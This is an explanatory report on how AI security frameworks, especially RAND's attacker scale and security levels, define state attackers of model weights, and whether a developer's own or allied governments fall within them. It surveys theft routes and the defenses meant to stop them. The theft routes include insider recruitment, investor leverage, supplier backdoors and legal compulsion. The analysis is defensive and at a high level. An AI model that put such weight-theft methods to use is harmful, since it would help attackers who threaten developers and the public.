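# How AI security frameworks define state attackers, and where friendly governments fit

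## What does it mean to plan against a state attacker?

AI security frameworks set out how to protect advanced AI models from theft, tampering and misuse. Research institutes, governments and the companies that build the models all publish them. Many rank possible attackers by strength, from amateurs up to states, and the top group usually has a general name like "nation-state actors". Few specify which states this includes. An American engineer who reads the phrase will probably think of China or Russia. It is less clear whether the phrase also covers the engineer's own government, or Britain's, and the answer affects how a company guards its models.

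### What there is to steal

The companies with the most to protect are frontier developers, which train models at or near the limit of current capability. A trained model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that the training process adjusts until the model's answers are good. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, likens the weights to a single computer file somewhere in the developer's lab. Having that file is equivalent to having trained the model, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars. (A thief still needs a good many specialized chips to run it.)

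A state could want a model's weights for several reasons, which do not all apply to the same states. The reason that gets the most attention is catching up technologically. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that "key adversaries" with stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage. This reason is strongest for a rival with its own AI industry, though it might also tempt an ally that has no frontier developer. A state might also want to remove a model's safeguards. According to the same agenda, many of the limits on what a model will do are in the weights or in parts closely tied to them, so whoever holds the weights can try to train the limits away. A state that runs its own copy can also ask it anything without the developer seeing the questions or closing the account. A friendly government that already buys access as an ordinary customer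 would still gain secrecy and freedom from the developer's control by having its own copy.

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. Weights are the asset with the clearest boundaries. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, covers the know-how behind the models. This know-how is spread across source code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can give it away in a short conversation.

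### The parts of a threat model

A security plan starts from a threat model, which states what the defender is protecting, from whom, and what those attackers can do. Suppose a developer in California keeps its weights in a data center in Texas and worries about an intelligence service. The asset is the weight file and the attacker is the service. The service's capability is the resources it can use, such as money, skilled staff, time and knowledge of unpublished software flaws. Its intent is whether it wants this file enough to commit those resources to getting it. Its access is its starting point, which might be the open internet, a bribed employee, a chip supplier or a court order.

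An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on its capability. When RAND (2024) announced the report on weights, it gave the example of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software a model runs on. An amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of doing this, while the most sophisticated, best-resourced state might have a more than 80 percent chance.

A friendly intelligence service differs from a rival one in intent and access. A rival is usually assumed to have strong intent but poor access. Hardly anybody expects the developer's own government to steal, but it has police powers and often has contracts with the company. A planner who ranks attackers by presumed intent will therefore put the home government near the bottom of the list, while one who ranks them by capability and access will put a government like that of the United States at or near the top.

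### Friendly to whom?

A developer's home state is the one where it has its headquarters and whose law binds it most directly. An allied state cooperates with the home state on defense or intelligence. "Friendly state" covers both, so which states are friendly depends on the developer. The table covers an American developer such as OpenAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The services listed are examples.

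| Developer | Home services | Allied services | Rival services |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US developer | National Security Agency (NSA), CIA, FBI | Britain's GCHQ, France's DGSE | Russia's SVR, China's Ministry of State Security, the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force |
| Mistral (France) | DGSE (foreign intelligence), DGSI (domestic) | NSA, CIA, GCHQ | SVR, Ministry of State Security, Cyberspace Force |
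| DeepSeek (China) | Ministry of State Security, Cyberspace Force | North Korea's services; more loosely, Russia's | NSA, CIA, GCHQ |

The NSA appears in all three columns, as a home service for OpenAI, an allied one for Mistral and a rival for DeepSeek. The Cyberspace Force's column also depends on the developer, and the force is part of the home state for the Chinese developer Zhipu. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devotes part of an annex to the force and Zhipu in a joint report on Chinese models. The middle cell of the last row is the weakest in the table, because China has few formal allies and Russia is a partner without a mutual-defense treaty.

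### Four ways to obtain weights

A state can steal weights covertly, legally compel the developer to hand them over, make an agreement with the developer, or seize the machines by force.

Most security writing is about covert theft. RAND's report lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories, starting with social engineering, or tricking people into giving up passwords or access. Theft can also involve a state-compromised insider, an employee or contractor whom a state has recruited, placed or coerced. The list also includes physical seizure, in the form of a "military takeover", which RAND treats as severe and rare. A rival would have to send troops across a border to do this, whereas the home state already has armed officers nearby.

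Compelled access means access by legal order. The nearest public example is a dispute over terms of use. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, until that Friday to allow the military unfettered access to its model, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). The threats included invoking the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for directing private industry. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials meant to use the software even if the company did not agree.

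It is uncertain how much the law would have let the government demand. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguished three possible demands. The government can clearly put its order ahead of other customers' for a product that a company already sells. It might also be able to demand the model without the contract terms that bar autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but that would depend on whether a model without those terms is the same product or a new one. An order to retrain the model without its safeguards looks much more like a demand for a new product. Rozenshtein thought courts might reject such an order, and pointed to a magistrate judge's refusal, under a different and weaker law, to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone.

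Neither disputed demand was for the weight file itself. A demand for the file would raise Rozenshtein's question in an odd form, because the file exists but Anthropic does not sell it. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied". The government could reply that the Act lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on such conditions as he thinks necessary, a power presidents have barely used since the Korean War. No court had to decide, and according to the legal site Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the threat within days and moved to cut Anthropic off instead. In *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported the formal designation in March.

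Agreed access has gone as far as putting a working copy of a leading American model on a classified government machine. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, the company agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from three national laboratories share. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August 2025 Venado was on a classified network and running OpenAI's o3 model. A press account quoted in a forum post, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, describes an OpenAI representative arriving with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases.

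Consent given under threat can amount to compulsion. Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth did not need to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change what the company did.

Security specialists normally call covert theft and armed seizure attacks, but leave legal orders to lawyers and agreements to sales and policy staff. This does little harm when planning against a rival state, because a rival has no lawful way to get an American developer's weights and nearly everything it could try counts as an attack. The home state can use all four routes, and the two it is most likely to use, legal orders and agreements, are not called attacks. An allied state falls in between. Its courts have power over an office or data center on its own soil, but they cannot easily give orders to a company based abroad. If the developer refuses an agreement, the allied state is left mostly with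 theft.

The events of 2026 give some support to the objection that a home government has no reason to steal what it can order or buy. When Anthropic refused, the government reportedly acted openly, first with a legal threat and then with a blacklisting. But the events also show that the lawful route can be public, contested and slow, which a government that wanted a copy quietly would see as drawbacks.

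### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports no known theft of model weights that had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. More than 100 experts produced the assessment, advised by a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations.

Later reporting qualifies that statement slightly but does not overturn it. On October 1, 2026, Reuters published a story by Alper, titled *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* in its French version, about letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights. Alper wrote that there were few known cases of alleged weight theft,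 rather than none. In December the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* noted that Reuters could not verify the claim, which concerns how exposed the companies are and describes no theft.

Two other kinds of incident are often confused with weight theft. The first is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model, copying some of its behavior but not its weights. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million such exchanges with its models between May and July 2026 to operators it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). The second is the theft of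 design information. In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how its technology worked. SC Media's *OpenAI breach in 2023 raises national security concerns* (2024) reports that executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, and that they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The breach became public in July 2024.

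That delay is a reason not to rely heavily on the clean record. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice, and a developer that does notice may choose not to disclose the theft. Thefts by a friendly intelligence service would be even less likely to appear in the record, since a company might hesitate to accuse its own government or a close ally. A count of thefts also excludes access that a state gets by order or agreement.

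### Two ways to define the attacker

A definition by capability describes an attacker by skill, money and access, whoever it is. A definition by identity describes an attacker by who it is. Here is an invented sentence of each kind, for an American developer:

- "We protect our weights against any organization that can put 500 trained specialists and several years of work into one operation."
- "We protect our weights against the intelligence services of foreign adversaries."

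The NSA can easily field 500 specialists, so the promise about specialists covers it. The promise about foreign adversaries does not, because to an American company the NSA is neither foreign nor an adversary. Britain's GCHQ is also large enough for the first promise to cover it, but the second does not, because GCHQ is foreign but not an adversary. Both promises cover China's Ministry of State Security. If DeepSeek made the same two promises, both would cover the NSA.

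Small differences in wording change which states count as attackers. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) plans for theft by "a foreign actor", which includes both GCHQ and the Chinese ministry and excludes only the home state's services. Khanna's "China or other hostile actors" also excludes GCHQ. Laws that define "foreign adversary" by a list of countries are narrower still. The common phrase "nation-state actor" is the hardest to classify, because it sounds like a description of who the attacker is, but writers often use it to mean a level of resources. RAND uses it this way in its scale, which runs from low-budget amateurs to "highly resourced nation-states".

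How a company defines state attackers also affects how it works with friendly governments. Experts who spoke to the Financial Times in December 2026 urged developers to work more closely with the US government, which has classified knowledge of what foreign services can do, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of the same investigation. This advice clearly makes sense for a company that defines its attackers as foreign adversaries. A company that defines them by capability would be asking for help from an organization that meets its own definition of an attacker, and would have to decide how much of its defenses to reveal.

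## Whom does RAND's scale of attackers include?

Any government with a large enough intelligence service, including the developer's own, can reach the top of the scale of attackers in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The scale ranks operations by the people, money, time and infrastructure behind them, whichever state they come from. However, when the researchers estimated how likely each kind of operation was to succeed, they mostly assumed a foreign state stealing in secret. For an American developer, those estimates fit Britain's GCHQ better than they fit the NSA.

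### How RAND built the scale

The researchers relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts, according to the methods chapter, or 31, according to the conclusion. Of the 32, fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government national security officials specializing in information security, and six more were prominent in the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations, and two specialized in insider threats. RAND does not name the officials' governments, though a disclaimer in the acknowledgments mentions the US government.

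The researchers first sorted attacking operations into five categories of operational capacity, from OC1 (the weakest) to OC5 (the strongest). They then listed ways to steal weights. They included a method if they found a real case in which it had worked, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely. They also included a few advanced methods because several experts testified that states had used them, although there was no public evidence. For each of the 38 methods on the final list, the researchers estimated each category's chance of success. Finally, they set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the category with the same number, and used the estimates to help decide which defenses belong at each level.

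The scores are rough estimates. Experts proposed scores, commented on drafts and debated them in workshops, but most commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, because some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The researchers disregarded any claim that a method was infeasible for a category if they knew of cases in which it had worked. Experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. They also gave very different answers about methods outside ordinary hacking, such as recruiting employees, entering buildings and tampering with suppliers' products. A home government has its biggest advantages in these areas, so the scores that matter most for it are among the least certain.

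### What makes an operation OC4 or OC5

Each row of the table describes roughly the strongest operation in its category.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None to start with |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target |
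| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, and state resources |

The 100 people in an OC4 operation have experience in fields including cybersecurity, human intelligence gathering and physical operations. They spend a year and up to $10 million on it. They also have vast existing infrastructure and can call on the resources of a state, such as legal cover and the interception of communications infrastructure.

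An OC5 operation has 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Their expertise in the same fields is years ahead of anything publicly known. They use the same state resources, as well as infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades.

Each category also has a title. OC4 is titled "Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions", and OC5 covers the "top-priority operations" of the top institutions. RAND tells readers to treat a title only as an intuitive example of who might belong in the category, because the definition below it supersedes it. An operation therefore belongs in a category if it has the people, money, time and state backing in the definition. OC4 and OC5 require the attacker to be a state or have a state's help, but any state qualifies, even if a phrase like "cyber-capable institutions" makes some readers think only of Beijing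 or Moscow.

The NSA passes this test easily. RAND illustrates the scale of state operations with figures for three countries, including the United States. The Washington Post reported that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. The Pentagon's 2020 budget for cyber operations was at least $3.7 billion, more than three times what an OC5 operation can spend in total. The other two countries are China, which a former FBI director implied had more than 175,000 hackers, and North Korea, which allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations.

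There is no such figure for Britain, but GCHQ employs several thousand people, so it could put 100 of them on one target for a year. An operation with 1,000 people over several years would take up a large part of its staff, so GCHQ might need a partner such as the NSA. A small ally's intelligence service might never reach OC5 alone.

The word "foreign" in one of the report's examples looks more like loose drafting than a decision to exclude domestic agencies. The figure that defines the categories includes "many foreign intelligence agencies" among its examples for OC4, but a later chapter repeats the example without "foreign". The examples also follow the words "This includes", so they are not a complete list, and an American agency with 100 specialists and $10 million still meets the definition. Even if "foreign" were a deliberate limit, allied services would still count.

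The categories describe operations, so the same intelligence service can appear at several levels. RAND thinks the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 ones. A theft of weights by the NSA would therefore count as OC5 only if the agency made it one of its highest priorities. A developer placing its own government on the scale has to judge how badly that government wants the weights, which the scale does not measure. RAND suggests that readers find the category that best fits the operation they are worried about, then adjust their defenses where the details differ. A company could accept every definition and still decide that it has nothing to fear from its own government, but it would be useful to record that decision as the company's own judgment about intent.

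### How likely RAND thinks they are to succeed

RAND scores each method from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. The score is for one operation against an average technology company with only the most basic security, equivalent to SL1. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. The score also reflects whether the attacker would accept the method's costs and risks if stealing the weights required it. Where a category contains many kinds of attacker, the score is for the one best at that method.

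Two of the methods are close to what a friendly government might do. RAND lists both under human intelligence, alongside bribery, extortion and placing spies as job candidates.

In an organizational leverage attack, the attacker gains financial or legal power over a company and uses it to get access. The attack might start with an investment or grant that looks innocent. The investor could then encourage a partnership with another institution, and the company might adopt that institution's software without realizing it had let an attacker in. In organizationally approved access, some or all of the company's leaders knowingly cooperate. The attacker might pay the company for the access, often in secret.

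| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational leverage | 1 (up to 20%) | 1 (up to 20%) | 1 (up to 20%) | 3 (40–60%) | 5 (over 80%) |
| Organizationally approved access | 1 (up to 20%) | 1 (up to 20%) | 2 (20–40%) | 3 (40–60%) | 5 (over 80%) |

An amateur with $1,000 and a lone professional with $10,000 both have little chance of pressuring a technology company or winning over its executives, and both score 1 for each method. At OC3, a ten-person group with $1 million still scores 1 for leverage but scores 2 for approved access. RAND does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that OC3 also includes insiders, and a senior insider may be able to approve the access. At OC4, both methods have about even odds of success, and at OC5 both have a more than 80 percent chance.

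These scores affect what a company defends against. Under RAND's rule, defenses against a method start at the lowest level where the matching category scores above 1. That is SL3 for approved access and SL4 for leverage. Leverage is also one of eight methods that are probably infeasible below OC4 but feasible for at least one of the top two categories. The researchers warn that many companies may not be aware of these eight methods.

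In both rows, the odds of success rise as the attacker gets more people and money. This makes sense for a foreign state that has to set up investments, hide its identity and win people's trust. A home government can often skip these steps. In the February 2026 dispute over Anthropic, the Pentagon applied pressure by threatening to use an existing law. Preparing a legal order might take a few lawyers several weeks, which is closer to an OC2 operation in size than an OC5 one. RAND gives both methods at most a 20 percent chance of working at OC2, a figure that would badly understate the chances of a government with a valid order.

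The definition of OC4 may partly solve this problem, because it includes "legal cover" among state resources. If the phrase covers a government's power to give orders to a company, an order from the company's home state belongs in OC4 or OC5, however few people work on it. But RAND does not explain the phrase, and it could mean only that a state protects its officers from prosecution. Either way, the scale mainly measures how much an attacker can spend, while part of a home government's advantage is that it needs to spend very little.

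The scale makes one exception for access. A disgruntled employee has far fewer resources than a ten-person criminal group, but RAND places both in OC3 because insiders have access to sensitive resources and defending against them takes a similar investment. The scale makes no similar exception for a government with legal power over the company. Outside attackers in OC1 to OC3 start, by definition, without access to the target. OC4 drops that condition, and OC5 includes access that a state has built up over decades. A government with long-standing contracts and contacts at a company could fit this description well, but the scores do not show how much those contacts would improve its odds.

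### Friendly services in the examples

An appendix to the report illustrates most of the attack methods with real cases. Many involve Russia, China, Iran or criminal groups, but a good number are American operations, some of them with allies. RAND lists these alongside the others.

RAND uses the case of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, to illustrate both attacks through suppliers and intentional backdoors, which are flaws that someone builds into a security system on purpose. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the company and had it weaken its machines' encryption, which gave them access to classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. The appendix also mentions reports that the NSA put a backdoor into Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method of generating the random numbers that encryption needs. These reports remain allegations, and RAND presents them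 as such.

RAND even uses the NSA's record as a benchmark for how well such backdoors work. It says that planting one in widely used infrastructure is challenging but possible for a small number of states and some large technology companies, and points to the NSA's "mixed success rate", which is partly public because of Edward Snowden's leaks. RAND gives intentional backdoors a score of only 2 for both OC4 and OC5.

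Other American examples concern zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. EternalBlue was a tool that exploited a flaw in a common file-sharing protocol, and the NSA reportedly found that flaw years before it became public. Vault 7 was a leak about the CIA's hacking tools. According to a Washington Post account that RAND cites, the CIA had zero-days for iPhones and Android phones, the main computer operating systems, and popular routers and web browsers. Employees of AI developers use the same products. Zero-days can also spread beyond the agency that found them. Chinese hacking groups have several times obtained ones that the NSA knew about years before they became public.

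Allies took part in some of the operations. Germany's intelligence service was a full partner in Crypto AG. The appendix also mentions Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program, several times. A Yahoo News story that RAND cites attributes the attack to the United States and Israel, with help from a Dutch mole.

These cases are good evidence that friendly services have the skills and patience of an OC4 or OC5 attacker, but weaker evidence that they would attack an AI developer. Crypto AG's machines gave access to other countries' secrets, Stuxnet was aimed at Iran, and none of these operations targeted model weights. The number of American examples is also a poor guide to how American services compare with others. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The Snowden and Vault 7 leaks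 exposed much about American methods, and services without such leaks may look less active than they are.

Three other cases are more relevant to a developer worried about its own government, because in each a state acted within its own territory.

In the first case, American border officers detained Sidd Bikkannavar, an American employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, when he came home from a trip to Chile, and pressured him to let them search his NASA-issued phone. RAND uses this to show that attackers can reach an organization's devices away from its offices, and notes that states often access devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection. An AI researcher who travels with a work laptop could face the same demand. The case shows only that an officer can get hold of a device, and a phone or laptop would not normally contain a frontier model's weights.

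The report's only example of organizationally approved access is Carnivore, a wiretap tool that the FBI used with court permission to monitor internet traffic in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The example does not fit the description very well, because RAND writes about organizations that cooperate and may be paid, whereas a company that receives a court order may have little choice. The footnote is also wrong, since it leads to an FBI page about the spy Robert Hanssen. Still, Carnivore is the clearest sign that the list of methods extends to the home state, because an American agency used it inside the United States under American law, which is closer to compelled access than to theft.

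In the most extreme case, Myanmar's army sent armed soldiers to break into data centers across the country on the day of the 2021 coup, and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND gives this as an example of a military takeover. It says foreign armies could begin to attack frontier models "as well" if the models become important to national security, and cites the attack on a nuclear power plant in Ukraine. So the seizure of data centers by a country's own army has already happened, while seizure by a foreign army is a prediction. The Myanmar case shows that a locked data center offers little protection against the local army, but it is weak evidence of how likely a seizure would be in a stable democracy, because the soldiers were overthrowing a government and did not come for AI models.

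Two general remarks in the appendix also apply to friendly governments. RAND writes that governments may require suppliers by law to undermine their products' security, or may reach secret agreements with them. It also warns about "break glass" access, which some systems keep for emergencies or legal compliance and which bypasses the normal controls. Law enforcement can be among those who have it. RAND worries mainly that an attacker could take over this access, which means that an arrangement made for a friendly government could also help a rival.

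### The caveat about home soil

RAND directly addresses the problem of the home state in one place, near the end of the chapter on attack methods, where it lists several reasons its estimates may be too low. For instance, attackers probably have methods that nobody else knows about, and many operations never become public. The last reason is that most of the analysis of states "assumes an attempt by a foreign nation to surreptitiously exfiltrate model weights". RAND says developers will have "a significantly harder time" than the report implies if they are based in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for "cyber or physical operations on their own soil".

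The caveat is a large concession, because the definitions depend on capability alone. It implies that two states with the same number of specialists and the same budget can have different chances of success, depending on where the developer is, and that the published odds are too low for a service in the developer's own country. An American developer can use the scores for GCHQ almost unchanged, because Britain would probably have to steal in secret. For the NSA or the FBI, the developer should treat the same scores as minimums, provided that the caveat covers the United States.

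RAND names no countries, so it is unclear which ones its caveat covers. China would qualify on almost any reading. The United States qualifies on a literal one, since the FBI is part of the American intelligence community and Carnivore was a domestic cyber operation. A narrower reading would count only services that act without meaningful control by courts, which would let most American developers ignore the caveat. The literal reading fits the wording better, because the sentence mentions the power of the state and makes no exception for operations that a court has approved. A test based on history could also miss a government that has never run such operations but might start once a model became valuable enough.

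The word "surreptitiously" also limits the analysis to covert theft. But the report includes examples of a court-approved wiretap and a military takeover, which is probably why the caveat covers only "most of the analysis". RAND also restricted the report to theft, copying and mimicry of weights, so a lawful order was marginal to its subject.

The caveat does not quantify how much harder a developer's position becomes. RAND provides no separate scores for home services and no advice to move up a category when the attacker controls the local courts and police. The missing adjustment would matter more for some methods than for others. Organizational leverage already scores 5 at OC5, the top of the scale, so the score cannot rise to reflect a home government's greater leverage. At OC4 it scores 3, though 4 or 5 might be more accurate for a government that can threaten a company with existing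 laws. Intentional backdoors score only 2 even at OC5, but the real odds could be much higher if a government can legally require a supplier to weaken its product. A developer could estimate these corrections itself, but it would be guessing, and two developers in the same country could reach very different answers.

Later work has taken up the scale. In its work on algorithmic insights, RAND matches five new security levels to five levels of attacker capacity and lists 44 methods of attack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes the name of its top level from the 2024 report and describes the attacker in much the same way, as the most cyber-capable institutions in the world, with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of the public. A developer that adopts these definitions is using a description of an attacker that fits its own government, but the caveat that the original odds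 were mostly worked out for other governments appears only in a single bullet point in the 2024 report.

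## Would RAND's security levels hold against a home or allied service?

SL4 and SL5, the two levels RAND designed to stop state operations, would probably protect an American developer from Britain's GCHQ about as well as from a rival service. They would protect it less well from the NSA or the FBI. Many of the measures are physical limits that work the same way whoever the attacker is. Others depend on the home government to investigate incidents, help vet staff or give expert advice. A developer that needed protection from its own government would lose this help, and might already have shown that government how its defenses work.

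RAND estimates that an SL4 system can "likely" stop most standard operations by leading states, but it claims only that an SL5 system "could plausibly" stop most of their top-priority ones. The experts it interviewed disagreed deeply about these levels. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to thinking no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 yet, partly because some of the technology did not exist.

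### Measures a company can run by itself

A frontier model's weights take up far more space than the text it produces, so a developer can send answers out through a connection that is too slow to carry the weights. Under SL4, hardware enforces this limit, for instance through low-bandwidth cables. RAND suggests limiting yearly output to about 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a model of 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), a size some models had in 2024, the limit is 50 gigabytes a year, and a thief who took over the entire connection would need 20 years to copy everything. The NSA would face the same limit as a Chinese service, because hacking cannot increase the speed of the cable.

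But a thief might not need the whole file. RAND points out that a model can still work well with only 4 bits of each weight, and that a quarter of some models might be enough to be dangerous. It advises developers to assume that at most a tenth of the file is useful to a thief. In the example, two years would then be enough to steal that part, unless the developer tightened the limit. The experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

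SL4 also keeps the weights on machines that are physically separate from everything else, except for a few connections through simple, specialized hardware. SL5 offers a choice between a completely isolated network and a new kind of sealed device. People can still take up to 50 gigabytes a month in total out of the isolated network on small storage devices if several colleagues approve. At that rate, people could remove the whole 1-terabyte model in 20 months, much faster than through SL4's cables, so the protection depends mostly on the people who review each transfer. A state could recruit or deceive those people, and a home state might also be able to give them a legal order.

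The sealed device would be a version of a hardware security module, which uses secret keys without ever releasing them. The AI version would store the weights, run the model and allow limited fine-tuning (further training), but would have no way to output the weights. RAND considers this far more robust than its other proposals, because no person or group could get the weights out. It would be especially valuable against a home state, since even a fully cooperative company could not extract the weights to hand over. Agents who seized the device could still use the model, and perhaps retrain it a little, but could not copy it. However, RAND knew of no working version, and the developer might still have a more accessible copy on the network where it trained the model.

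At SL5, even authorized staff may not work with the system alone, which makes it harder for any state to rely on a single recruited employee. A home service might find it easier than a foreign one to recruit two, because helping one's own government can feel like a duty. RAND also warns that recruiters can easily lie about who they are and tailor their story to an employee's beliefs. A Chinese officer could pose as a CIA officer, for example. Rival states could therefore exploit any informal exceptions that a company let its staff make for the home government.

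SL5 also includes an "irrecoverable key policy" for the keys that unlock the weights. It bars any system for retrieving lost keys and any alternative way in, such as "break glass" access. This leaves no spare route for a home agency to demand or a rival to find, but if the company loses a key, it loses that copy of the weights. The policy does not stop a company from unlocking the weights in the normal way and copying them for an agency. Under the SL3 rules, which also apply at SL4 and SL5, a company can make a full copy if several people approve, including a senior executive.

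SL4 also requires a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights or the machines that hold them, and RAND makes no exception for governments. Read literally, the policy would have ruled out the agreement that put OpenAI's o3 model on a classified machine at Los Alamos. But RAND also wants to protect models that a separate organization runs on its own premises, so it probably did not mean to ban every such agreement. A developer that adopts the policy would need to decide whether its own government is a third party.

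### Measures that depend on the home state

Some of the recommendations are fully effective only if a government agency helps. The table shows how an attacker from a friendly government would affect these recommendations for an American developer.

| Recommendation | If a home service attacks | If an allied service attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tell staff how to report suspected illegitimate access outside the company, for example to the FBI if a senior company official is involved (SL4) | The report goes to the attacker's own government | The FBI can investigate, if it is willing to accuse an ally |
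| Monitor staff with direct access to the weights, if possible with support from counterintelligence agencies (SL4) | The agencies may learn who has access and what could put pressure on them | The agencies can help, but may pay more attention to rivals |
| Get guidance from national security agencies on tamperproof enclosures (SL5) | The attacker may know the enclosure's weaknesses | The guidance is useful, unless the two governments share those weaknesses |
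| Get the wider help from the national security community that SL5 will likely require | The government can refuse, or attach conditions | The help is available as usual |

The middle column describes the worst case. The NSA, CIA and FBI are separate agencies, and one might investigate another that had broken the law. But if the government as a whole had approved an operation, a company could hardly count on any of them for help.

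RAND also borrows many American government rules that a company can follow without the government's help and without giving it any access. For example, SL4 includes the security controls of FedRAMP High, a federal program for cloud services, but does not necessarily require the certificate. A company's program for people with direct access to the weights should match the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. At SL5, protection should be equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret information in its most restricted category.

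Government encryption standards could contain a deliberate weakness, like the NSA's alleged backdoor in a standard random number generator, and a developer that follows them has to trust that they don't. Still, following a published standard makes a developer less dependent on the government than asking an agency to vet staff does, because outside experts can examine the standard and sometimes find the flaw.

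The people a company hires can also tie it to the home state. For SL4, RAND recommends a security team of about 100 people, including at least ten with hands-on experience with hacking groups at the level of a capable state, in attack as well as defense. In the United States, someone who gained experience in such attacks legally probably did so at the NSA, the CIA or the military. Hiring former officers makes sense, and they are not agents of their old employer. But a team made up of them might have little practice in defending against American methods, and some might hesitate to treat former colleagues as suspects.

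SL4 also calls for a red team, outside specialists who stage attacks on the company, with a proven record of dealing with "capable foreign intelligence services". For an American developer, experience against the Chinese or British services would count, but experience against the NSA would not. Experience against the NSA would count for Mistral, which is French. The requirement therefore includes allied services but leaves out those of the developer's home state.

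The rules on investors have the same gap. At SL4, a company vets its investors thoroughly, so that nobody can use money to put inappropriate pressure on its security. RAND suggests using an American agency's guidelines on "Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence" to work out which roles and relationships to check. The guidelines exist mainly to protect classified work at private contractors from foreign interests. A British state fund that wanted a board seat would count as foreign, but the US government and an American fund that invested on behalf of the CIA would not.

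This gap is easy to close, because RAND's basic instruction to vet investors doesn't mention nationality. RAND notes that the guidelines were written for a different purpose and offers them only as help. A developer could remove the word "foreign" from the guidelines' questions and ask them about every investor. This would matter most for organizational leverage attacks that start with an investment.

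### When several layers share a supplier

RAND asks for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because strong attackers will probably break some of them. A layer is independent if the company believes that layer would stay secure even if an attacker completely undermined all the others. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not come from RAND.

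Suppose a developer has eight layers, and each fails in half of all attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all eight fail in the same attempt is:

0.5⁸ = 1/256, or about 0.4 percent.

Now suppose four of the layers come from one supplier, which the attacker controls half the time. When the attacker controls the supplier, those four layers all fail, and only the other four remain. The chance that those four fail is 0.5⁴, which is 1/16 or 6.25 percent. When the attacker does not control the supplier, all eight layers work as before and the chance is still 1/256. The overall chance is:

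(0.5 × 1/16) + (0.5 × 1/256) = 3.125 percent + 0.195 percent, or about 3.3 percent.

The attacker now succeeds about once in 30 attempts instead of once in 256. In the next table, only the attacker's chance of controlling the supplier changes.

| Chance that the attacker controls the supplier | Chance that all eight layers fail |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 30 percent | 2.1 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.3 percent |
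| 100 percent | 6.25 percent |

RAND's range for an OC5 operation using an intentional backdoor has a midpoint of 30 percent and mostly assumes a foreign attacker. For a home government that can order the supplier to cooperate, the figure might be 100 percent. The developer would then have only four working layers, the number RAND asks for at SL4, even though it paid for eight.

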